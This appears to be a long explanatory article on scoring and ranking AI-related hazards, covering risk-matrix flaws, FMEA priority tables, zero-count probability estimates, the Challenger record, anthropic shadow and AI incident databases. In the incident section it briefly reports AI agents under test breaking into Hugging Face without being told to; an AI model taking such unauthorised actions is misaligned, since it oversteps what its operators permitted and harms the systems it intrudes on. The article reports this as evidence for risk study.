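| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 8, 0 | 1.33, 2.00, 2.67 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 16, 64, 256 | 6, 4, 11 |

The rankings change from row to row, although the evidence about fraud, intrusions and blackouts stays the same. On the product, C is a close second with the first set of numbers, scores zero with the second, and scores four times as high as the runner-up with the third. The average is steadier, but A overtakes B when the numbers double.

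The errors can favour either small, frequent events or large, rare ones. Krisper compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. On his four-point scales the car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, giving 6, while the plane scores 4 and 1, giving 4. The plane leaks 200 litres a year and the car about 26. (Krisper puts the car at about 100 litres, which looks like a slip, but the ranking is wrong either way.)

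In his other example, taken from Cox, the opposite happens. One fuel leak releases an ounce five times an hour, and another releases 10 pounds once a week. A US military standard would arguably give the weekly leak the higher risk rating, although the hourly leak releases 52.5 pounds a week.

### When adding scores is legitimate

Adding scores is sound if each scale is logarithmic, meaning that each step up multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so adding these scores is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent.

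A frequency score of 0 means one event a year, and each additional point means a tenfold increase. Of the three hazards, A scores 4, B scores 1 and C scores −2.3. On the same kind of scale for dollars lost per event after the response, they score 4, 7 and 11. The sums are 8, 8 and 8.7, which are the base-10 logarithms of expected annual losses of $100 million, $100 million and $500 million. The sums rank the hazards in the same order as these losses because the dollar figures can be recovered from the scores.

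The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has guidelines for Formal Safety Assessment in which assessors add a frequency index from 1 to 7 to a severity index from 1 to 4. *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guidance page from the UK Ministry of Defence for its own safety engineers, explains that the total can be read as the logarithm of the risk. The United Kingdom proposed Formal Safety Assessment in 1993, and the IMO approved the guidelines in 2002. *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026), a submission from IACS, the association of ship classification societies, reports that the method has proved useful for writing rules on complex safety issues.

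Steps on different scales have to represent the same proportional change or be weighted to correct for the difference. If a step on one scale means a tenfold change and a step on another a fivefold change, the second step should count for about 0.7 of the first. In the official's ratings for A, B and C, four steps cover a two-million-fold difference in frequency, or roughly 38-fold per step, but only a fivefold difference in the share of damage that gets past the response, or about 1.5-fold per step. A step in response capacity should therefore have about a ninth of the weight of a step in frequency, but the simple average weights them equally.

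Rounding also reduces precision. The Ministry of Defence points out that when each band on both axes spans a factor of ten, the risk within a single cell can vary by a factor of 100. C leads A and B by only a factor of five, so whole-number scores could easily hide the difference.

Even with matching steps, raters need to agree on what they are measuring. Car engineers who follow the safety standard ISO 26262 add ranks for severity, exposure and controllability, meaning how well people can avert harm in a dangerous situation. A total of 10 brings the strictest requirements, and Krisper says that lowering it to 9 can halve the development effort. But the standard lets engineers define exposure either by how often a situation occurs or by what share of operating time it takes up, and switching definitions can change the rank completely. Raters would presumably face the same choice with an AI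 agent that runs all day but rarely touches a bank account.

A logarithmic scale cannot include zero, so anyone who uses one has to assign a positive frequency to an event that has never happened, as FEMA does by setting a minimum frequency for tsunamis.

### Cox's results on risk matrices

Many organisations avoid explicit arithmetic by using a risk matrix. They plot frequency against damage on a grid like the British register's and colour its cells green, yellow or red. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analyses these grids mathematically and finds that the problems remain. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, which Cox calls range compression, and it can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

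Cox asked what a matrix would need in order to agree with frequency times damage at least roughly. *Eight to Late*, a blog on project management, goes through the argument in Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009). There are three requirements:

- Every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green cell.
- A small increase in frequency and damage must not take a hazard straight from green to red.
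- Cells that cover similar levels of risk should have the same colour, at least for red and green.

The first requirement alone means that a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. Points with equal risk lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because higher frequency offsets lower damage. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so the curve through the middle of a shared edge passes through both cells. Some points in the green cell then lie above the curve and some in the red cell lie below it, so some green points have a higher risk than some red ones, which violates the requirement.

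A 3×3 matrix can meet all three requirements only if its left column and bottom row are green, its top right cell is red and its other three cells are yellow. If hazards were spread evenly over that grid, only about 12% of random pairs would consist of one red and one green hazard, the only pairs whose colours guarantee the right order. A review of oil and gas papers in JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, found that most had coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

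The green bottom row is the part of the theorem that matters most for a hazard with no record. In a matrix that meets the three requirements, an event in the lowest frequency band is always green, however much damage it would do. As in the British register, the lowest band runs down to zero, so each of its cells contains some events too improbable to matter, and a red cell there would rank those events above larger risks elsewhere. C would be green even though its expected loss is five times that of A or B, because the colour reflects the width of the band rather than anything the official knows about blackouts.

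Giving the lowest frequency band a lower limit of, say, one in a million a year would remove this constraint, because the cell for the worst damage would then have a minimum risk above zero. This is one advantage of logarithmic axes. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) found that logarithmic axes ease some of the limitations of linear ones and better separate hazards of very different sizes.

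### How a matrix can do worse than chance

Cox's most serious result concerns hazards whose frequency and damage are negatively correlated, so that more frequent hazards tend to do less damage. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes his example. It uses a 2×2 matrix in which low frequency with low damage counts as low risk, high frequency with high damage counts as high risk, and the two mixed cells count as medium risk. Every hazard's frequency equals a constant minus its damage.

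Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, the line between low and high is at 0.5, and each hazard's frequency and damage add up to 0.75. A hazard with damage of 0.7 then has a frequency of 0.05 and a true risk of 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, and the matrix rates it medium. A hazard with damage of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35 and a higher true risk of 0.14, but the matrix rates it low. Every medium hazard has a risk below 0.125, and every low hazard has a risk of at least 0.125. The matrix therefore puts two hazards in the wrong order whenever it rates them differently, whereas a coin toss would give the right order half the time.

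Real hazards don't lie on a perfect line, but the more damaging ones are often rarer. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern in many, if not most, uses of a matrix, because safety work has already made the most serious events rarer. A, B and C follow it too. In a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, Cox accepts that matrices can be very useful when frequency and damage rise together. That helps little with AI hazards if the common ones are frauds and the feared ones have never happened.

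Vatanpour and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by building a matrix for 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, so the conditions for Cox's problem were present. Range compression occurred, since risks in the low category ran from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference. But no infection in a higher category had a smaller risk than one in a lower category. Such a reversal appeared only after the researchers added four artificial hazards generated from a curve they had fitted to the data.

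The researchers conclude that users should not abandon matrices entirely, but should use them to inform decisions rather than determine them. The result is only partly reassuring, because the sample was small, the severity figures were the researchers' own judgements, and their logarithmic scales probably made reversals less likely than in Cox's example.

### The risk priority number and its replacement

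Manufacturers encountered the multiplication problem in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways a product or process could fail and decide which to fix first. Engineers traditionally rated each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A 10 for detection means that checks are likely to miss the failure. Multiplying the three ratings gives the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000.

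Quality Digest (2020) gives an example of two failures that both score 240. The first is rated 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection, and the second is rated 3, 8 and 10. Inspectors catch nearly all cases of the first, but any they miss can kill a customer. They miss most cases of the second, which is at worst a minor annoyance. The older method addressed this by requiring attention for any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, regardless of its score.

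In its FMEA manual, AIAG (2008), the Automotive Industry Action Group, a US trade body, suggested that engineers should not use the risk priority number as their primary means of assessing risk. In 2019 the group published a joint handbook with VDA, the German car industry association. According to the announcement, AIAG (2019), the handbook replaces the number with "action priority" tables, a change also listed in VDA QMC's white paper, *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023). The tables give the most weight to severity, then to occurrence and then to detection. SAE International has also introduced the method in its engineering standard *J1739* (2021).

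A lookup table avoids arithmetic on ordinal ratings. The people who write the table decide how urgent each combination of ratings is, so they can rank a potentially lethal failure above an annoyance if they think it belongs there. An AI developer could use the same approach to give "never observed, but plausible" its own row instead of putting such hazards in the lowest frequency rating, though someone would still have to decide how urgent that row is.

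### Matrices as aids to discussion

Defenders of matrices usually claim less for them than critics assume. The Ministry of Defence recommends them early in a project as a rough first screen for issues that need detailed analysis, and says non-specialists understand them easily. It also says a matrix should not be the only technique used for complex or high-consequence issues. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings, but argues that the discussion a matrix prompts is sometimes more useful than the rating. In a separate reply to Cox, he argues that the objections apply to badly designed matrices and that few people use 2×2 grids in practice.

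Comparing scores can show experts that they are picturing different incidents, which is useful whatever score they settle on. For example, if one expert gives a blackout a 1 for frequency and another gives it a 3, they may discover that one had imagined a national outage and the other a local one. But better design fixes only some of a scoring grid's faults. Range compression, where different risks get the same score, occurs in any grid because every cell covers a range of risks.

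Assessors can also change the result by dividing hazards differently, which the Ministry of Defence calls "accident splitting". If the official lists a blackout of each of the ten regional grids separately, each has an expected loss of $50 million and ranks below A and B. She can still add the ten dollar figures to get the total of $500 million, but she can't add ten green cells to get a red one.

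*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested whether matrices communicate well, using two online experiments with 2,699 participants in total. In the first, 1,426 people saw two flood risks either in one of three versions of a matrix or in a short paragraph of text, then answered questions about the risks. Eighteen of the questions required them to compare changes on scales with unequal steps. Across the two experiments, matrices were not always better than text.

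People understood a scale with fivefold steps better when the levels were labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind the study, reports that people using its redesigned matrix got 11 of the 18 comparisons right. This was an improvement, but they still got seven wrong, and comparison is the matrix's main purpose. The participants were members of the public, so experienced risk managers may do better.

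Weather services face similar problems when they use matrices to decide on warnings. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) proposes a framework that would make the warnings coherent and let forecasters check them against what happened. Nobody can run that check for an event that has never occurred.

### Counting the response twice

The last term in the formula, the share averted, is easy to count twice. In the example, fraudsters take $50,000 per fraud, banks recover 80%, and victims lose $10,000. The victims' reported losses therefore already reflect the recovery. If a scorer starts from those losses and applies the 80% reduction again, the loss per fraud falls to $2,000 and A's expected annual loss to $20 million, a fifth of the correct amount.

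Krisper observes that many methods leave out a separate factor for control because assessors can represent it as a lower probability or a lower impact. That works if they do it consistently. But they count the response twice if one assessor estimates the damage of a blackout assuming that engineers will restore power within two weeks, and another then lowers the score because the engineers are good. The simplest safeguard is to record beside every damage figure whether it applies before or after the response, and which response it assumes.

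The opposite mistake is to understate the damage by using a loss figure from a better-prepared place. For example, the typical loss might be $10,000 where banks freeze transfers quickly, but $50,000 in a country where they can't.

A recent proposal for scoring AI risks shows how much depends on this term. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, suggest that a score may follow this formula, with each component on a scale from 1 to 5:

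risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5)

The scoring scheme is designed to limit double counting. For instance, it splits a system's complexity into two factors, counting autonomy towards impact and model complexity towards likelihood. But the control term is a problem at both ends of its scale, because the best rating, 5, reduces any risk to zero and the worst, 1, still reduces it by 20%.

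If the official reverses her ratings for lack of response capacity, the control ratings are 5 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. The scores are then 0 for A, 3.6 for B and 4 for C. A disappears from the ranking even though $100 million a year gets past the banks. Murphy and Matthews say organisations still need to test the framework in practice, and changing this term would be a simple fix.

Double counting can also involve frequency. A safeguard that blocks an intrusion before it does harm lowers the number of events, while a team that restores the data afterwards lowers the damage. "Control effectiveness" could mean either. If the event rate comes from recorded incidents, the safeguards in place at the time have already reduced it, so reducing it again for the same safeguards would count them twice.

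### Response capacity that nobody has tested

Banks can use thousands of fraud cases to measure the share of damage averted, but there are no cases of C, the blackout, so any figure above zero is a prediction. If an emergency plan that nobody has used on a comparable event could avert 80% of the damage, C's expected loss would fall from $500 million to $100 million, level with A and B. At 90%, it would fall to $50 million, and C would move from first to last in the ranking.

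A fixed percentage is probably the wrong way to describe such a response. In Paté-Cornell's account, a system fails when the load on it exceeds its capacity. A hospital generator with fuel for four days averts nearly all the harm of a one-day power cut but much less of the harm of a three-week one. Its record in short outages is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in long ones. Assessors can learn more from partial failures, which show how close the load came to the limit.

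The event may also disable the response to it. Paté-Cornell warns that an external shock such as a flood can hit several parts of a system at once, including those meant to back each other up. In a blackout, repair crews, telephone networks and fuel pumps may all lack the electricity they need. Rating response capacity separately from the hazard hides this problem, because a team that deserves a high rating in general can still be useless in the event being scored.

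With so little evidence, the official could calculate C's loss once with no response and once with the response described in the plan. If C ranks first in one case and last in the other, testing the plan in an exercise may be more useful than scoring the risks again.

### Total risk or risk reduced per dollar

Cox also objects that the categories in a matrix are no basis for allocating resources. Even a perfect ranking by expected loss would not be enough, because the largest risk is not always the one that money reduces most. Suppose the official can spend $10 million a year on one of four measures, whose effects are again illustrative.

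| Measure | Effect | Loss avoided per year | Loss avoided per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: screening of telephone calls | 30% fewer frauds | $30 million | $3 |
| B: stronger network security | 50% fewer intrusions | $50 million | $5 |
| C: extra guards on grid control software | 2% lower probability | $10 million | $1 |
| C: spare transformers | 20% less damage | $100 million | $10 |

The best and the worst uses of the money are both measures against C. A ranking of hazards can't show this, since it lists C only once. The ranking still helps her decide where to look for measures, because a small percentage reduction in a very large loss can be worth more than eliminating a small loss. For the final decision, she should rank the measures themselves.

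People who choose from a matrix may not give likelihood and impact equal weight. Sutherland and colleagues asked participants whether a city should spend its money on moving a flood risk one step down in likelihood or one step down in impact, at the same cost. Participants tended to prefer lower impact, and redesigning the matrix made no difference. In the expected-loss formula, halving the frequency reduces the loss as much as halving the damage, so neither option has a built-in advantage. A government that fears extreme losses might have good reason to favour lower impact, but the matrix doesn't show how much of the extreme loss a one-step move would remove.

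Ranking by loss avoided still requires the official to estimate C's probability, but she no longer needs an exact figure. If the probability is 0.05% a year instead of 0.5%, the transformers avoid only $10 million a year in losses, which just covers their cost. She needs to know only whether the probability is above that break-even point of one in 2,000 a year, or above one in 400, where the transformers become a better purchase than network security.

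## What a count of zero says about frequency

The official should buy spare transformers if the yearly probability of an AI-run blackout is above one in 2,000. Her only direct evidence is that no such blackout has happened. Statisticians have a standard way to turn a count of zero into an upper limit on a probability. It works well when the count covers thousands of similar trials, but with only three years of data, the limit is too high to rule out much.

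### The rule of three

Suppose an event has the same probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a run of n trials without the event would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet had a particular disaster. The rule divides 3 by the number of operations to give an upper limit on the risk, with about 95% confidence. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can therefore put the risk of death at no more than about 1%. The 3 is used because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The paper gives the rule for samples above 30, and smaller samples need the exact formula.

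The bound applies to the probability, not to the number of future events. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, point out that people have wrongly taken 3 as a reasonable upper limit for that number. If the true probability is 3/n, the next n trials will produce more than three events about 35% of the time.

The official can also use the rule to calculate how long a record they would need to support a given limit. To show with 95% confidence that the blackout's probability is below one in 2,000 a year, they would need about 6,000 years without a blackout.

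### How much the prior decides

When a count is zero, the observed frequency is also zero, which is a poor estimate of the probability of anything that could happen. An upper bound is not a best estimate either. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable solution in classical statistics for counts of zero and concluded that the problem needs Bayesian methods. These start from a prior, a distribution of belief over the possible probabilities before the data arrive.

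For yes-or-no trials, the usual prior works like imaginary past trials, *a* with the event and *b* without it. After *n* real trials with no event, the estimated probability of the event is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). Laplace's rule sets *a* and *b* to 1, which gives 1/(*n* + 2). This treats every probability as equally likely at the start. The Jeffreys prior sets both to 0.5, which gives 0.5/(*n* + 1).

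For events that can occur at any moment, the gamma-Poisson estimate of the yearly rate after T years without an event is a/(b + T), where the prior is equivalent to having seen a events in b years. With a prior of one event in 100 years, the estimate after three years without an event is 1/103 per year. The value of a can be a small fraction, but it must be greater than zero. Publishable Stuff (2014), a statistics blog, notes that one popular prior, with a = 0 and b = 0, yields no valid probability distribution when the count is zero.

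The table applies these methods to records with no events. The last two priors match the official's highest and lowest estimates for the blackout.

| Method | 3 trials or years | 24 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% upper bound (exact) | 63% | 11.7% | 0.30% |
| Laplace | 20% | 3.8% | 0.10% |
| Jeffreys | 12.5% | 2.0% | 0.05% |
| Gamma-Poisson, 1 event in 100 | 0.97% | 0.81% | 0.09% |
| Gamma-Poisson, 1 event in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.009% |

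After three years without an event, the estimates range from 20% to 0.01%, a 2,000-fold difference from the same data. For a blackout that would cost $893 billion, the expected annual loss is $179 billion at the highest estimate and $89 million at the lowest. After 1,000 trials without an event, the range is only elevenfold, but some of the difference is permanent. The Jeffreys estimate stays at about half the Laplace estimate however long the run of zeros, because it starts with half an imaginary event instead of a whole one.

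*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that the Laplace and Jeffreys priors, which statisticians often call noninformative, can substantially affect the result when the count is zero. With ten trials, symmetric priors of this family put the 95% limit anywhere from just above zero to 23.8%. They also place half their weight on probabilities above 50%, which hardly anyone would believe about a drug's side effects or a yearly catastrophe. So Laplace's 20% isn't a neutral starting point for the official.

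Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior based on real knowledge. Their example is a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. An established agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients (0.15%), and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. A prior centred on 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%, gives an estimate of 0.022%.

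That estimate may be too optimistic. At the old rate, there would have been a 78% chance of no reactions in 167 patients, so the data are weak evidence that the new agent is safer. Yet the estimate fell to about a seventh of the old rate, because the prior had the weight of only 28 patients. With the same average and the weight of 5,000 patients, the estimate would have fallen only to 0.145%. Anyone who uses an informative prior therefore has to justify its weight as well as its average.

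Entering the upper bound in the risk score instead of using a prior can make a danger look less likely, even though it seems more cautious. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn girl who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder came to 1.8% with the rule of three's upper bound as the test's false-positive rate, and 5.3% with an estimate of that rate based on prior medical knowledge.

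Ranking hazards by their upper bounds would push the newest ones towards the top. A hazard with no incidents in three years of data would have a bound of 63%, and one with none in 300 years would have a bound of 1%, even if the two were equally likely. Expected annual loss should be calculated from the average of the distribution, and the upper bound should be reported beside it to show how little the data rule out.

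### Twenty-four safe flights

The Space Shuttle shows what can happen when people read too much into a run of successes. Before *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. The exact bound for 24 trials is 11.7%, so the record was compatible with an average loss rate of one flight in nine.

NASA's managers thought the risk was far lower. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among management. He noted that at management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. By the rule of three, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss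 to support that figure.

The 24 safe flights provided little evidence for either estimate over the other. A run of 24 had a 79% chance of occurring if the risk of loss was 1 in 100 per flight and a 99.98% chance if it was 1 in 100,000, so it favoured management's estimate by only 1.27 to 1. The loss on the 25th flight favoured the engineers' estimate by 1,000 to 1. If these were the only two possibilities, a manager who was 99% sure of the lower figure before the first flight should have been about 11% sure of it after the accident.

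The fleet flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011, according to NASA's *The Space Shuttle*, and lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003. Two losses in 135 flights is 1.5%, or about 1 in 68. The engineers' figure implied 1.35 losses, while at management's figure the chance of two or more was about one in 1.1 million. (Bryan O'Connor, NASA's director of shuttle operations, gave a different figure for the earlier official estimate, 1 in 10,000, in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. That would make two losses roughly a one in 11,000 event.)

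Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. NASA's *Shuttle Risk Progression* later used the agency's risk model and 30 years of experience to recalculate the danger at different stages. The space news site collectSPACE reports the results as a 1 in 9 chance of disaster on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, including *Challenger*'s last. On those figures, the chance that the first 24 flights would all be safe was only about 7%, so the programme had been lucky. The recalculated risks are model estimates, not observed rates, but they are just below the 11.7% bound.

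### Years, models or conversations

If the official counts the first three full years after ChatGPT's launch as three trials, the exact upper bound on the yearly probability of a blackout is 63%. (The shortcut 3/n would give 100%.) A fourth year without a blackout would lower it to 53%. The chance of three years without a blackout is 97% under her highest estimate and 99.97% under her lowest, so the record favours the lowest by only 1.03 to 1.

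She might try to get more data by counting something other than years. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers released 200 models in those three years and people held a trillion conversations with them. Next year she expects another 100 models and 1.2 trillion conversations. The table converts each count into a probability of at least one blackout next year. Laplace's estimate of that probability is m/(n + m + 1), where n is the number of past trials and m is the number expected next year.

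| Unit | Past trials | Upper bound per trial | Trials next year | Upper bound for next year | Laplace estimate for next year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years | 3 | 63% | 1 | 63% | 20% |
| Models released | 200 | 1.5% | 100 | 78% | 33% |
| Conversations | 1 trillion | 3 in a trillion | 1.2 trillion | 97% | 55% |

The bound of three in a trillion per conversation gives the weakest of the three yearly bounds, although it sounds reassuring. Counting smaller units adds no information about the yearly risk. If the number of conversations had stayed level from year to year, the conversion would have given 63% again. The bounds differ only because the units grow at different rates, and choosing a unit means assuming that the risk grows at the same rate.

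None of the units is obviously right. Counting by conversation treats a recipe request and an attack on a power grid as equal opportunities for a blackout. Counting by model gives a small translation system the same weight as a frontier model. Counting by year ignores growth. The most relevant unit may be serious attempts to attack a grid with AI, but nobody has a complete count of those.

This is a form of the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate a base rate, and any event belongs to many such sets with different rates. Feynman describes a dispute over which reference class to use for the shuttle. A range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 rocket flights, of which 121 failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman left out the early flights of new designs and thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, or perhaps just under 1 in 100 with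 special care. The shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, so he doubled these rates to get its risk from booster failure.

NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets carried no crew. For a crewed vehicle, they wrote, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also noticed that they refused to use the history of those rockets but cited the history of crewed flight. Crewed vehicles do receive more care, which was a reason to adjust the failure rate, but nothing in the record justified lowering it to 1 in 100,000.

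The rocket record would have given NASA a fairly good prior. Mature rockets failed 1 time in 50 and each shuttle had two boosters, so the prior would have been one loss in 25 flights. After the 24 safe flights, the estimate becomes 1/(25 + 24), or about 2%. The shuttle's final loss rate was 1.5%. The official could likewise build a prior for the blackout from grid attacks that did not involve AI, then adjust it for the difference AI makes.

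### When past trials are unlike future ones

According to O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*, the rule of three requires independent trials with a constant probability. AI conversations meet neither condition. Copies of one model share the same flaws, so a million safe conversations in similar circumstances are closer to one trial than to a million. The probability also changes, because developers keep replacing the models with more capable ones.

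A record with no incidents can be much weaker evidence about next year if the rate is growing. Suppose the blackout's yearly rate doubles every year, because more attackers have access to AI and the systems get better at attacking. The past three years, most recent first, are then equivalent to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year at next year's rate, or 0.875 of a year in total. The upper bound on the chance of a blackout next year rises from 63% to 97%. If the rate grew tenfold each year, the three years would be equivalent to about six weeks, and the bound would be practically 100%.

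If an incident can happen only once AI systems pass some threshold of capability, the past may contain no relevant trials. For example, if only a system that can plan a long attack by itself could black out a grid, the event was impossible before such a system existed. A count of zero from those years provides no evidence about what the system would do.

Risk can also fall with experience. Feynman counted 16 serious failures of the shuttle's main engines in about 250,000 seconds of running, 13 in the first half and three in the second, as engineers found and fixed the faults. He still allowed for at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, which gave a probability of 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

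AI developers fix faults, but a new model can have faults that its predecessor lacked, so it is uncertain whether the risk is rising or falling. If the official treats the hazard as growing, she has to state how fast she assumes it grows, and she can try several rates. She can also look for near misses. The space shuttle's booster seals had eroded on flights before the Challenger disaster, but a count of lost shuttles left this out. NASA took the safe return of those flights as evidence of safety. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

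### Events that would leave no observers

A catastrophe that killed everyone would raise a different problem, because nobody would be left to record it. Every surviving population finds zero such events in its past, however dangerous its world is. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that historical frequencies therefore understate the risk. This is an observation selection effect, meaning that the evidence includes only what someone could have survived to observe.

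In their simplest model, a catastrophe has probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Given that people exist today, the probability that the catastrophe occurred is:

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues use the example of a volcanic eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. If the probability of such an eruption (P) is 0.5 and humanity's chance of surviving it (Q) is 0.1, survivors have a 1/11 chance of finding one in their past. The true probability is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so they conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates for events certain to extinguish humanity. They mainly discuss natural hazards, and the bias is smaller where there is other evidence, such as direct counts of asteroids.

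Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but denies that survivors should correct their estimates for it. Suppose the geological record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, which humanity survived. The probability of that record is:

11 × P × (1 − P)^10 × Q

Q multiplies the result by the same amount whatever P is, so once the number of eruptions is known, humanity's survival is not evidence for one value of P over another. The expression is largest when P is 1/11, the observed frequency, where it is 72 times larger than when P is 0.5.

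The 5.5 is what survivors should expect to find if they already know that P is 0.5. Thomas agrees that, *given* survival, a low observed frequency suggests a higher true frequency. But long survival is also evidence that potentially fatal events are rare, and the two effects cancel. He considers it base-rate neglect to count only the first effect.

Thomas tests this with two characters. Jack lives on Earth and could not have observed a fatal eruption in its past, while Jill, who lives on Mars, could have. If both study the same record, Jill can plainly treat Earth's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything she knows about Earth, and Thomas sees no reason why learning "I am Jack" should change his estimate. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 forum post, makes a similar argument about a planet where the colour of the sky depends on past catastrophes. Observers who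 already have the historical record learn nothing more about the risk from the colour.

Survivorship bias does occur in other settings. Someone who selects ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns little from finding that none had a fatal heart attack. If the same ten people had been selected when they were young, their survival would be good evidence for the diet. The disagreement is about which of these cases humanity resembles.

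Thomas's answer depends on the premise that people should match their beliefs to known chances in the ordinary way, even when the outcome affects how many observers will ever exist. He expects this premise to be controversial. Some theories of self-locating belief conflict with it, and their results can depend on which observers are included in the reference class. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, a paper about life elsewhere in the universe, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose conditioning on all the evidence a reasoner has. They find that the choice of reference class then makes no substantive difference, provided the class is large enough.

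Thomas has the better argument about the toy model, since the likelihood of the record peaks at the observed frequency. But the dispute matters little for AI. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, three years without an extinction-level AI event carry no information about its probability. If Thomas is right, those years rule out yearly probabilities above 63%. Humanity has survived for about 200,000 years, which would put the rate of extinction from natural causes below roughly 1 in 67,000 a year by the rule of three, but AI systems were absent for nearly all of that time.

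## Incident records and near misses

No AI system has blacked out a power grid, but some have done things that resemble the early stages of such an attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. The official can count events like this to get a base rate for intrusions, or she can treat each one as a near miss for something larger and ask how close it came.

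### Three collections of AI incidents

Anyone can submit a report of actual or alleged harm involving AI to the AI Incident Database. A human editor gives each new event a number and files later reports of it under the same number. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 148 numbers from May to July 2026, ending at 1618. The roundup for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) started at 1153, so the editors added 466 numbers in twelve months.

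The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, automates the work. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that it starts from a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. One language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The same models then label the individual articles, and the majority can overrule the first label. Another model writes a summary and compares it with the ten most similar entries, to avoid listing an event twice. (The page gives the yield as around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.)

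In mid-September 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,000 entries, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Part of the difference is that the OECD also lists hazards, which it defines as events that could plausibly lead to harm. Of 16 entries it displayed for the first half of that month, eight were hazards. They included a bank chief's warning about job cuts, a security forum in Beijing and an argument over whether AI will crash the price of Bitcoin. Only one was clearly a near miss, in which a 15-year-old in Argentina had used ChatGPT to plan a school attack and police raided his home before he could carry it out.

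The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify and grade the entries in the AI Incident Database. It does not collect reports of its own.

### Grades from a language model

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original method, which sends two requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The model first summarises the incident, lists the reported harms and assigns a type of risk and a cause. It then grades the harms using only that structured information, because the commentary in press reports had contributed to mistakes. It also writes a short justification for each decision so that people can trace errors.

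The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* grades harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), using quantified criteria. Each incident originally received a separate grade in ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy, and the repository has since expanded these to 13 categories. Mylius does not claim that a 4 for privacy is as bad as a 4 for physical harm, so adding or averaging grades across categories is not justified.

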